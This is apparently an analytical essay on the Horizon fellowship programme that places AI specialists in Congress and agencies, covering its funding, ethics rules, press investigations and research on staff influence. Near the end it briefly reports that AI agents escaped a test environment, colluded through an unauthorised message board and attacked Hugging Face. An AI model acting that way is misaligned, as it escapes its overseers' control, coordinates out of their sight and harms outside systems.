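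The sources of later money are harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists gifts in 2024 of $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable and $300,000 from the Daffy Charitable Fund. All three manage donor-advised funds, accounts whose holders give money to a charity and later recommend where it should go. The tax filing names the charity that manages the account but not the person who recommended the gift. Giving What We Can, the EA pledge organisation, gave $104,741 under its own name, and another foundation gave $125,000. The donor-advised funds supplied about 98% of the money in those five gifts.

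Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its donors, like its fellows, "span the ideological spectrum". The filings don't show whether this is true. The $11 million could have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, from staff of AI companies, or from people with no stake in AI. Donors have ordinary reasons to use such accounts, including convenience and privacy, so the practice is not a sign of wrongdoing. But it prevents outsiders from finding out whose money paid for a fellow, which is the first thing they would need to know to assess a possible conflict of interest.

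Horizon also gives grants to other organisations that run their own fellowships. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another compilation, lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Counting only Horizon's own fellows might therefore miss others its money supported, although these grants could also have paid for other work.

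The number of people Horizon has placed depends on what is counted. Its 2027 call refers to more than 100 other fellows and alumni, and an earlier job advert, Mediabistro's *Program Director*, credits the fellowship with placing more than 100 experts in think tanks, Congress and agencies. The advert separately claims "many dozens" of job moves through advice and headhunting. Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes it as help for people who need contacts or a few months of funding to enter the field, not a full-time placement. Some charity directories give totals of more than 150 placements, which may combine these programmes or count a person like O'Neil once for each host. The figure of 100 or more fellows is safer, though it includes people placed in think tanks, which make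 no government decisions.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* assessed Horizon favourably when it had placed just over 50 people. Founders Pledge researchers interviewed current and former fellows and others in Washington policy, who praised Horizon's ability to secure good posts. The researchers also found that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. However, Founders Pledge is not a neutral judge, because it recommends Horizon to donors. Fellows are also likely to speak well of a programme that has just given them a salary and a career. The assessment is decent evidence that Horizon gets people into jobs, but the interviews could not show whether policy improved as a result.

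### The legal basis in agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows temporary exchanges of staff between the federal government and certain outside bodies. The Washington Examiner states that the Act lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress or in the president's administration. The Act's definitions, in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code (govinfo), show that this is right for the administration but apparently wrong for members' offices and committees.

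An outside nonprofit meets the definition if one of its principal functions is to offer advisory, research, educational or development services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An organisation that trains specialists for government can reasonably claim to qualify. The definition of "Federal agency" includes every executive agency and military department, so a fellow can go to the Commerce Department or the Pentagon under this arrangement.

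The definition also lists some bodies that serve Congress: the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Government Publishing Office, the Botanic Garden and the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress stopped funding in 1995. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. The list does not include the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices, and a senator's personal staff is not much like the agencies listed. An AI specialist could use the Act to join the Library of Congress, whose researchers write briefings for members, but a fellow in a senator's office needs a different legal basis.

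Under the Act, an assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. A person on detail to an agency counts as its employee under the main criminal laws on conflicts of interest. Those laws bar officials from taking part in a particular matter if they know that they, their spouse or their outside employer has a financial interest in it.

Conflict-of-interest law works well for an engineer on loan from a frontier developer, who could not help decide a contract for which the developer was bidding. It is much less useful for a charity's fellow. If Horizon remains the fellow's employer, the law covers Horizon's financial interests, which few decisions about AI would affect. A donor's shares in an AI company do not count as the employer's interest. The law also doesn't cover policy aims, so a fellow may advise on chip exports even if a donor cares deeply about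 them. Restricting such work would be hard to justify, since nearly everyone with relevant expertise has opinions about the subject and has worked for someone who shares them.

### The rules in Congress

The House and the Senate each set their own rules for fellows, and the Senate's are stricter. Senate Rule 41 (*Political Fund Activity; Definitions*) applies when a Senate office uses someone's full-time services for more than 90 days in a calendar year. Anyone who is not already a government employee must agree in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct as though they were Senate staff. The fellow's outside pay then counts as a Senate salary of the same amount under the rule.

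That last provision matters because parts of the code apply only above certain salaries. The U.S. Senate's *Conflict of Interest* rule (Rule 37) bars staff who earn more than $25,000 and work more than 90 days in a year from joining a firm to provide professional services for pay. A fellow whom Horizon pays $130,000 is well above the threshold, even though the Senate pays her nothing.

Rule 37 also forbids staff from using their position to advance a bill whose main purpose is to enrich themselves, their immediate family or a small class to which they belong. A fellow who owned shares in a frontier developer could not push a tax break written for that company's shareholders. A law requiring every large developer to test its models would almost certainly fall outside the rule, even if a donor wanted it, because its main purpose is not to enrich anyone.

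Disclosure begins sooner. When someone paid from outside the federal government works for a Senate office for more than four weeks, the supervisor must report this to the Select Committee on Ethics, unless the person normally works less than eight hours a week. The supervisor files a report when the fellow starts, at the end of each calendar quarter and when the fellow leaves, so a year's placement produces at least five. Each report must state the source and amount of the pay. For a Horizon fellow, the supervisor would naturally list Horizon as the source. The rule does not require the supervisor to list Horizon's own funders, so an accurate form could leave a reader unaware of Coefficient Giving or of whoever gave through the donor-advised funds.

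In April 2016, the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, examined all the available forms at the Senate's public records office and found that some senators had employed fellows without filing the required reports. People had to go to the Capitol to see the forms, which became harder during the pandemic. The examination is ten years old and predates Horizon, so we can't infer from it how well offices comply now, but it does show that a missing form is poor evidence that an office had no fellow.

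House Rule 24 generally bars members from accepting work by volunteers or by people whom an outside body pays to do congressional duties, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). The rule is meant to stop private money from supplementing an office's official budget. The committee recognises a limited exception for interns, volunteers and fellows. That exception, not the 1970 Act, allows Horizon to pay someone in a representative's office.

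As a condition of the exception, House members and their staff may not raise, receive or distribute contributions for a programme that places fellows in House offices. A representative who wants an AI expert can therefore accept one from Horizon but cannot ask a wealthy supporter to fund the fellowship. This blocks the most direct way for a legislator to arrange the outside help that theorists of lobbying describe. The condition does not stop a donor from funding the programme without a request from a member.

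A fellow who receives no House salary is not a House employee, but the House Ethics Committee recommends that each office require its fellows to follow House rules. POGO instead reads the committee's manual as requiring fellows to comply with the House code of conduct. The House has no equivalent of the Senate's written agreement and quarterly reports, and POGO found "no disclosure at all" there and no records to inspect. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2026) still lists fellows under staff whom the House does not employ.

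Under House guidance, offices should also not give outside-paid fellows duties that would benefit the sponsor, apart from what the fellow learns. This is easy to apply to a company. If Lockheed Martin paid for a fellow, the office should keep that person away from Lockheed's contracts. It is unclear what would count as a benefit to a charity. Horizon takes no policy positions, so in a narrow sense no bill can benefit it. But if the sponsor includes Horizon's donors, and progress towards their policy aims counts as a benefit, then almost any AI safety bill would be off limits and an AI fellow would have little to do.

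*Staff Rights and Duties FAQs*, the committee's guidance, requires that a House volunteer's work be of significant educational benefit to the volunteer and not replace the duties of regular staff. Fellowship programmes have a similar educational justification, but Horizon and TechCongress also promote their fellows as a remedy for an office's lack of expertise. The two aims are compatible, since a fellow can learn a great deal while doing useful work. Still, an overstretched office will be tempted to use a fellow as a free member of staff, which the House prohibition was meant to prevent.

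The rules in both chambers deal best with personal enrichment and with sponsors who sell things. A charity that promotes a cause can sponsor a fellow who believes in it without breaking any of these rules. If both chambers required the programme to name its largest donors on a public form, that would close part of this gap without stopping anyone from serving, and critics would have less reason to guess about the funding.

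### Older fellowships and TechCongress

Outside organisations were paying for congressional fellows decades before AI lobbying became a concern. The American Political Science Association (APSA) began its programme in the 1950s, and AAAS has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, with scientific societies paying for many of them. Fellows do staff work. APSA's *Fellowship FAQs* compares the role to that of a congressional staffer and bars fellows from outside activities that would conflict with it. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, pays for health professionals to spend a year working on policy in Washington. Its Health Policy Fellows *FAQs* describes an orientation from September to December, followed by a full-time assignment from January to at least August.

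In several of these programmes the sponsor has an obvious interest in the fellow's subject. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* presents as an achievement the work of two former fellows, Caffrey and Bradley Williams, on the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law that Congress passed in June 2024. The society's members build, run and study reactors, so they have a professional and often a financial stake in such a law. If funding a specialist who then works on their own subject counts as capture, the term applies to the society's fellowships as well as to those in AI safety.

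Horizon's defenders can fairly say that it did not invent the model, but the precedent does not prove that the model is harmless, since Congress may have been too relaxed about the nuclear fellows. The funding also differs. Dozens of scientific societies with competing interests pay for AAAS's congressional fellows, while one couple's fortune launched Horizon. Diverse sponsors make it less likely that a single view of a subject will dominate, though each society could still greatly influence its own small field.

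TechCongress is closer to Horizon in subject. Travis Moore, who had spent six years as an aide to a House Democrat, founded it after he found he could not keep up with technology questions, and modelled it on the Robert Wood Johnson fellowship. By early 2026 it had placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, and 16 more had just begun work as the class of 2026. Moore said two-thirds of its graduates move into public service or nonprofits.

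TechCongress fellows have worked on many subjects besides AI. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection in 2019 but went to the office of the Speaker of the House, where she worked on a bill to extend broadband and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. Lars Erik Schonander, who came from a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, spent his year with the Senate Small Business Committee on the renewal of a research grant programme. The antitrust report did not serve the interests of large technology companies, which is some evidence against the idea that technologists in Congress work for their old industry. However, a reporter chose to interview these two fellows, so they may not be typical. Horizon's $240,000 grant gives TechCongress some financial connection to the AI safety community, although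 the programme covers too many subjects to be well suited to promoting a single cause.

### How large a presence this is

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That total of 15 is small compared with the influence over AI policy that Politico attributed to Horizon's network in 2023. It is also smaller than TechCongress's intake for 2026 alone, and it suggests that at most about one in seven Horizon fellows went to Congress.

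The House and Senate employ somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 people in members' offices, committees and leadership offices, depending on whom one includes. With 15,000 as the total, the calculation is:

15 ÷ 15,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The 15 fellows would make up 0.15% of 10,000 staff, or 0.075% of 20,000. The share at any one time was probably lower, because the fellows did not necessarily all serve at once.

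But this share is a poor measure of influence over AI policy, because most congressional staff never deal with AI. They answer letters, manage schedules, help constituents with pensions and visas, or cover subjects such as farming and transport. The better comparison is with the staff who handle AI, weighted by the time they spend on it, since an aide responsible for technology often also covers telecommunications, trade and several other subjects.

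Nobody knows how much staff time Congress gives to AI, but some invented figures show how much the fellows' share of it could vary. If 500 aides each spent a tenth of their time on AI, they would do the work of 50 full-time people. Fifteen fellows serving at once and working only on AI would then supply 15 of 65 full-time equivalents, or 23%. If 1,000 aides each spent a fifth of their time on AI, the same fellows would supply 15 of 215, or 7%. With the original 500 aides but only five fellows, the share would be 5 of 55, or 9%.

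All three results are far above 0.1%, so pointing to the size of the whole congressional workforce does not answer the concern. The 23% figure is unreliable too, because it assumes that every fellow works only on AI and that permanent staff spend very little time on it. Hours are also a rough measure of influence. A fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation, may write a draft that becomes the basis of a bill, while a fellow with a junior member of the minority party may write careful memos that nobody outside the office reads.

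## What press investigations of the fellowships found

Press reports have revealed more than official records about which offices hosted AI fellows and what those offices were working on. Politico published the best-known investigation in October 2023, as Congress was starting to consider how to regulate AI. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and that the fellows had close ties to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks.

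### Politico's findings in October 2023

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, lists the hosts that Politico named:

- Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the chief allies of the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue.
- Senator Richard Blumenthal, a senior member of the Judiciary Committee who had just announced a plan to license AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.
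- The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, both of which help to write AI rules.
- The Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State.

This list is the most valuable part of the investigation because it shows that a few fellows worked for the senators then leading on AI, where they could reach the people who would decide what went into a bill.

The ties to AI companies also go beyond Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, so he had a financial stake in a frontier developer as well as a policy aim. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor. These ties give several people a reason to care how the companies fare, but they do not show what any fellow wrote or advised.

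One of two larger conclusions that Politico's sources drew was that attention to distant dangers would distract Congress from rules on present harms that would "tie the hands of tech firms". This was a fear about what Congress would do later, and confirming it would require evidence that work on discrimination, privacy or fraud stalled in the host offices after a fellow arrived, while similar work went ahead elsewhere.

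The other conclusion was that the network's policies would help OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, who researches how to audit algorithms, made this argument to Politico. According to The New American, a right-wing magazine, she argued that Open Philanthropy wanted a licensing regime because only a few large, well-funded firms could cope with one, and those firms were in its network. Her economic point is sound but limited.

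Her claim about motive is harder to support. Some Open Philanthropy staff did favour licensing. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy there, had included a licence for frontier models in a public list of his own tentative ideas in April 2023. But a sincere fear of catastrophe would also explain that preference. Evidence that the foundation preferred licensing rules more lenient towards large developers than safety required would help to separate the two motives.

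Some of the coverage made claims that the facts don't support. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although the foundation had published the names and hosts of its 2022 fellows. Lazzaro also wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. The Washington Examiner made the same mistake about members' offices two years later.

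She compared the fellowships with ordinary lobbying, on which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million in 2022. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, or about 4% as much. But spending is a poor measure of influence here, because fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

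### How Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that the foundation and Horizon were separate. He said Horizon's founders at first ran the fellowship "as consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up their own legal entity and pay fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

Horizon's published procedure gives donors no role, which supports Zwetsloot's reply for the period after Horizon became independent. His own description of the first class weakens the reply, because if the organisers were consultants to Open Philanthropy, the foundation was their client and the programme belonged to it. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently from the start and that the relationship was "really hands-off". That may well be true, but it describes how the foundation chose to behave,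 and only the people involved know whether anyone at the foundation commented on a candidate.

Horizon's independence also depends on its funding. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, more than Horizon spent in its first independent year. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that the foundation's launch grants gave Horizon some time but that it now had to raise money widely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named two other supporters, the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. The latter appears to be the fund of Joe Lonsdale, a conservative investor who co-founded the software company Palantir. If so, this partly supports Horizon's statement that its donors come from across the political spectrum, though it doesn't show how much each of them gave. The Washington Examiner reports that millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation,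 which manages accounts for wealthy donors and so raises the same difficulty as Horizon's other anonymous gifts.

Horizon's second reply is that it does not screen applicants for ideology. Its published criteria are consistent with this. In the listing for its *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon asks for demonstrated knowledge of a technology, requires no policy experience and welcomes historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. It also says it values "attitude", a vague criterion. The listing appeared on an effective altruism website, and an earlier one appeared on LessWrong.

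According to the Washington Examiner, the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, has taken Horizon fellows, and some fellows have published essays that attack apocalyptic arguments about AI or warn against burdensome regulation. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. The essays are better evidence than this source, who was anonymous, friendly to Horizon and relying on conversations at social events. They rule out the possibility that Horizon strictly requires fellows to hold certain beliefs about AI, but it could still prefer applicants who do.

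Horizon's third reply is that it has no policy goals and accepts no money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Outsiders cannot check how often Horizon has turned a donor away. As worded, the rule also allows money from a donor who wants the government to take catastrophic AI risk more seriously but doesn't ask for any particular bill. Such a donor could fund AI specialists, expecting many of them to share this concern.

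The last reply is that each host office directs its fellow's work. Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on Russian biotechnology. He said another had helped run the health department's programme of free home Covid tests and masks. The work on equity audits contradicts the claim that fellows attend only to distant dangers, but Zwetsloot chose these examples while answering critics.

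Reporters could use public records to test this reply in some places. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request documents from a federal agency, including the assignments and drafts of a fellow at the Department of Homeland Security. The Act does not cover Congress, so a senator's office can keep its drafts private. This makes a fellow's influence hardest to check in the congressional offices that attracted the most attention.

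### Fellows whose salaries came from technology companies

In December 2023, Politico reported a second arrangement. Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were supporting the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which was paying for AI fellows in Congress. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* describes the resulting concern that companies facing new rules were trying to shape discussion of them in their own favour.

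The AAAS fellowships use the same mechanism as Horizon's, but their sponsors have different interests. Microsoft and Google sell AI products and could lose money directly under a strict law, so their support fits George Stigler's theory that industries acquire their own regulation much better than a charity's grant does. If the source of the money is enough to condemn a fellowship, the case against the AAAS fellowships is clearer than the case against Horizon's.

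AAAS's long-standing reputation makes it harder to see which companies are funding a particular fellow. The disclosure rules have the same gap as with Horizon, since a Senate form that names AAAS need not mention Microsoft. The House's advice about duties that benefit a sponsor would be easy to follow if Google paid the fellow directly, but it is less clear how an office should treat a company that gives money to the sponsor.

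The two groups of donors may also overlap, because Horizon has given money to AAAS. A fellow from AAAS could therefore get their salary from a scientific society, a software company or, indirectly, a donor who fears AI catastrophe.

Comparing these fellows could test the charges of capture better than either story does alone. If donors steer policy through fellows, offices with company-funded fellows should become more lenient towards large developers, and offices with Horizon fellows should become more interested in extreme risks. If both kinds of office just produce more AI bills of the sort their members already favoured, the added staff matter more than who sponsors them. Politico's reports identify the groups to compare but do not measure any difference between them.

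### RAND and President Biden's executive order

Politico's other story of December 2023 reported that the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the US government, had played a major part in drafting the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Effective altruists, including RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had taken senior posts there in recent years, which led to accusations inside the organisation, according to The Daily Beast.

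RAND staff were advising the White House from outside, so this is not a case of placement. It is still the best-documented example of people with ties to the AI safety community affecting the text of a government decision. Several pieces of evidence point the same way:

- Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that the White House would soon announce, the Washington Examiner reports.
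- Politico reported that a senior RAND information scientist and colleagues gave the White House substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests.
- A RAND spokesperson accepted that staff had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, made six policy recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. In a letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that the order contained all six (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

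The match is better evidence than a diagram of friendships, because it connects specific advice to a specific document. However, the order came only six weeks after the testimony, and White House officials must have been working on such a long text well before they finished it. Alstott may have given them the ideas, they may have given the ideas to him, or both may have drawn on proposals that were already circulating. Dated drafts would show which of these happened. It is fair to conclude that RAND staff influenced the order's wording, but without the drafts we can't tell whether it would have required less of developers if RAND staff had not been involved.

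In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday defends the work as part of RAND's normal job of researching important topics and sharing the results. Governments do ask RAND for such advice, and a White House that wanted technical rules would have been foolish to write them without it. But the defence does not address conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, according to Cruz. Matheny was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose Anthropic's board, while RAND staff were advising on rules that would apply to Anthropic.

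Cruz's letter is partisan, and much of it accuses the Biden administration of censorship. It also contains mistakes. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was a trustee at Anthropic, but the company says Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. He also put Matheny on Horizon's board, though the Washington Examiner says only that he was once on its advisory board.

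He also claimed that the order let officials monitor every company that was developing an AI model or even thinking of it. In fact, the reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which only the richest developers could afford, and to some smaller models trained on biological data. This makes it harder to argue, as Cruz did, that the order protected established companies, because they would be the first to have to report. The duty could still become a barrier for a rival that grew large enough to train such models, but filing reports would cost it little compared with the computers.

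Cruz asked Matheny to identify every employee and fellow who had worked on the order or received pay from another organisation. Horizon has placed fellows at RAND, so an answer could show whether any of them helped to draft the order. The reporting on RAND's role does not name any Horizon fellow who did.

### Following the bills

A few proposals came from offices that had a Horizon fellow at the time. The first was Blumenthal's 2023 licensing plan. The case is awkward for Horizon because the fellow had come directly from OpenAI, which the plan would have regulated.

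Blumenthal had other sources for the licensing idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed it at a public hearing that Blumenthal chaired in May 2023, so OpenAI didn't need a fellow to bring it to his attention. Blumenthal also wrote the plan with a Republican, Josh Hawley, whose office Lazzaro does not list as a host. The fellow may still have affected details such as which models would need a licence or how strict the tests would be, which can be worth a great deal to a company.

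The Senate's disclosure forms should show whether Blumenthal began speaking about licensing before or after the fellow arrived, but not who drafted the plan.

The second proposal is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. It would have amended the 2018 export control law to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. The Washington Examiner found that, while the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker NVIDIA's dealings with China. The newspaper asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. Senators added the measure to their version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

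This is a more promising lead than the licensing plan because the dates fit, but limits on chip exports also have many supporters outside the AI safety community. Congressional offices often ignore questions from reporters, so we can infer very little from the silence. Warren's part in the letters suggests that concern about NVIDIA was not limited to Banks's office, although her office could have had a fellow too.

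Congressional offices can also get help with chip policy from TechCongress, a fellowship programme with a much broader mission. *Where They're Serving* lists export controls among the topics on which its 2026 fellows advise their offices, along with AI, privacy and energy. That class has 15 members, one fewer than Roll Call reported.

It is also unclear which companies would have gained from the GAIN AI Act. Frontier developers buy huge numbers of chips, so a rule that put them ahead of foreign buyers should have suited them, but Altman had argued that a lack of advanced chips was not holding American firms back. NVIDIA was the obvious loser because it would have had less freedom to choose its customers. A commercial explanation would require evidence that a developer with ties to Horizon's donors wanted the bill, and the Washington Examiner offers none.

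No published record shows that a fellow wrote any sentence of either proposal. Even if one did, the source of the fellow's salary would not explain the senator's decision. If the fellow in Banks's office had written all of the GAIN AI Act, Banks could still have asked for a bill to restrain NVIDIA and left the legal language to the fellow. He could have picked the fellow's draft from several, including one by a permanent aide. Or he could have had no interest in chips until the fellow persuaded him to take up the issue. Horizon's payment would be the same in all three cases, but only in the third would the fellow have changed what the senator wanted.

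Horizon fellows have worked for members of both parties, who disagree about much of AI policy. If the same donors helped pay for fellows on both sides, the funding also can't explain why their host offices behave differently. Investigators can use funding ties to decide where to look, but the useful evidence after that is a draft, an email or a colleague's memory of who suggested what.

### The later investigations

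In autumn 2025, the Washington Examiner counted fellows by party, named Banks's office as a placement, and confirmed that other fellows had worked at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House. It also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who described the programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

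Stretton's description fits the company-funded fellows at AAAS better than it fits Horizon. Some Horizon fellows came from AI companies, but Horizon is a charity, and its founding donors made their fortune at Facebook. His broader objection, that fellows should not work on policies their funder has an interest in, is more serious, although it would apply equally to the American Nuclear Society's fellows.

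In 2026, reporters and campaigners turned from the fellowships to the movement behind them. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced Humans First, a group that campaigns against AI companies from the political right, to a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and its early money to Open Philanthropy. This is a real discovery about who pays for advocacy, but it concerns a public campaign, which voters and legislators can see and challenge in a way they cannot with a memo inside a Senate office.

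Most of the later material followed public alarm about AI in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican introduced a project to map the whole movement and said the work began after Coxon's post spread. AFP reports that the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, called the movement "The AI Doomsday Cartel". A cartel is a group of rival producers who agree to limit output, so the label might describe a pact among AI companies to slow down, but it does not describe a programme that pays congressional fellows.

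The Stanford Review made the most detailed case in October 2026, but its article does not identify a single placed fellow. It alleges that effective altruists planned to turn the Hugging Face attack into public demand for a slowdown, and its evidence is mainly biographical. One organiser of an open letter by AI company employees had used an effective altruism forum since 2015 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from a fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud. The grant predates that job, since Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in 2022 and the organiser worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025. The article also cites a former romantic relationship and an old flat-share as links.

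The article's chronology is also a problem. It presents activity in Congress as part of the build-up to Dario Amodei's call for slower development on 12 September. Representative Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act the same day. The employees published their letter five days later, and Coxon resigned in September, so neither event could have caused the bills. Obernolte was also amending an existing bill, so the Hugging Face attack cannot have given him the original idea.

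The article reports that Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign for 2025–26 and second for Lieu's. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so this money must have come from Anthropic's employees or a political action committee. The contributions are still relevant to the charge that frontier developers seek favourable rules, and anyone can check them in the filings. The article also reports that the Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post appeared, so he must have arranged publicity in advance. Someone who had given up a job to warn the public would have good reason to do that, whether or not a movement was behind him.

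The article overstates the size of the attack. It reports that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape and gain access to outside systems, but the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Effective altruists dispute that their movement is a coordinated organisation. AFP's reporter met several at a conference in New York, where Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, said that people interpret the movement's values differently. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, described the lack of a leader or spokesperson as an advantage. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and a movement without a leader can still contain small groups that plan together. But if thousands of people share a label and a web forum, membership alone is poor evidence that any two members agreed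 on a plan.

Older reporting has the same weakness. The Daily Beast inferred that Edouard Harris, a co-author of a report on AI risk, at least shared many effective altruist views because he had spent years on the forum LessWrong and once collaborated with Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute. Harris insists that he is not an effective altruist. Taking part in a forum doesn't show that someone shares its members' views, since people often join discussions to disagree.

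The Stanford Review listed 27 members of Congress who had reposted Coxon's warning. A reporter investigating the fellowships could compare those names with the offices that have hosted Horizon fellows, and then look at how members without a fellow from the same parties and committees responded.

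## What studies of congressional staff and lobbying have measured

No known study isolates the effect of AI fellows on Congress. The closest research covers permanent staff and former staff who became lobbyists. This research gives a rough idea of how much difference an aide usually makes and whether outside ties affect an aide's work.

The main difficulty is telling whether aides influence legislators or work for legislators who already agree with them. In the 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon noticed that legislators' votes closely matched the positions of the aides who advised on those votes. He thought hiring explained most of this, because legislators choose aides who agree with them and aides apply to legislators they like. Michael Malbin, who did fieldwork in Congress in the same decade, concluded that many aides shaped legislation on their own initiative, and called them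 "unelected representatives". If a senator and an AI fellow both favour licensing, the fellow may have influenced the senator, or they may have agreed before they worked together.

### Aides who change offices

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, tried to separate the two by following aides who moved from one House member to another between the 1990s and 2010. If aides carry skills and opinions with them, members who have employed the same aide should resemble each other more than their party, district or seniority would predict. The model is:

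*y* = *ρWy* + *Xβ* + *ε*

In this model, *y* is a member's score, *Wy* is the average score of the colleagues who have shared an aide with that member, *X* covers traits such as party and seniority, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is *ρ*, which measures how similar linked members' scores are. Montgomery and Nyhan ran the model on two scores. One rates a member's effectiveness by how many bills they introduce, how substantial the bills are and how far they get. The other places members on a left-right scale based on their votes.

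The effects were small. For effectiveness, *ρ* was 0.043 among members who had shared senior aides, such as chiefs of staff. The average member scores about 1, so if the average score of a member's linked colleagues rose from 1 to 2, the model would add only about 0.04 to the member's own score. When Montgomery and Nyhan added policy aides to the network, *ρ* fell to 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. For voting, they found no detectable effect with senior aides alone, but a *ρ* of 0.028 when they included policy aides.

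Even these figures may partly reflect matching. As a check, Montgomery and Nyhan ran the effectiveness test on senior aides who had not yet moved. An aide who joins an office in 2007 cannot have affected it in 2003, so *ρ* should be zero. The estimate was 0.027, with a margin of error wide enough to include both zero and the main result. The 2003–2004 Congress had the highest effectiveness figure of the seven studied, 0.193, but the test on future moves gave 0.215 for that Congress, so offices that would later share an aide already resembled each other.

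A one-year fellow is more like a policy aide than a chief of staff, so the small voting effect is the closer comparison. It is still a distant one, because the study left out the Senate and all committee staff, and a fellow who serves in a single office creates no link between members. The study also measured influence almost entirely within parties, since fewer than 50 of the 12,938 senior and policy aides had worked for both. Horizon places fellows in Republican and Democratic offices. If those offices grew more similar on AI because their fellows had taken the same course and kept in touch, the study's method would not detect it.

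### How much of an office's output comes from its staff

In their working paper *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, Kao and Ji (2025) found a much larger effect, although they measured something different. They studied how much of the gap between productive and unproductive House offices comes from the staff and how much from the member. They used payroll records for about 15,000 aides from 2016 to 2022 and focused on the roughly 2,800 who changed offices. If an aide moves from office A to office B, and A then produces fewer bills while B produces more, the aide was probably productive.

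The calculation adds up the estimated contributions of all the aides in each office. Suppose one office puts its name to 20 new bills a quarter and another to 10, and the first office's aides together account for four more bills than the second's. Staff then account for four of the 10 bills in the gap, or 40%. Kao and Ji's main estimates of this share range from 37% to 49%. The estimate rose to about 65% when they included aides who never changed offices.

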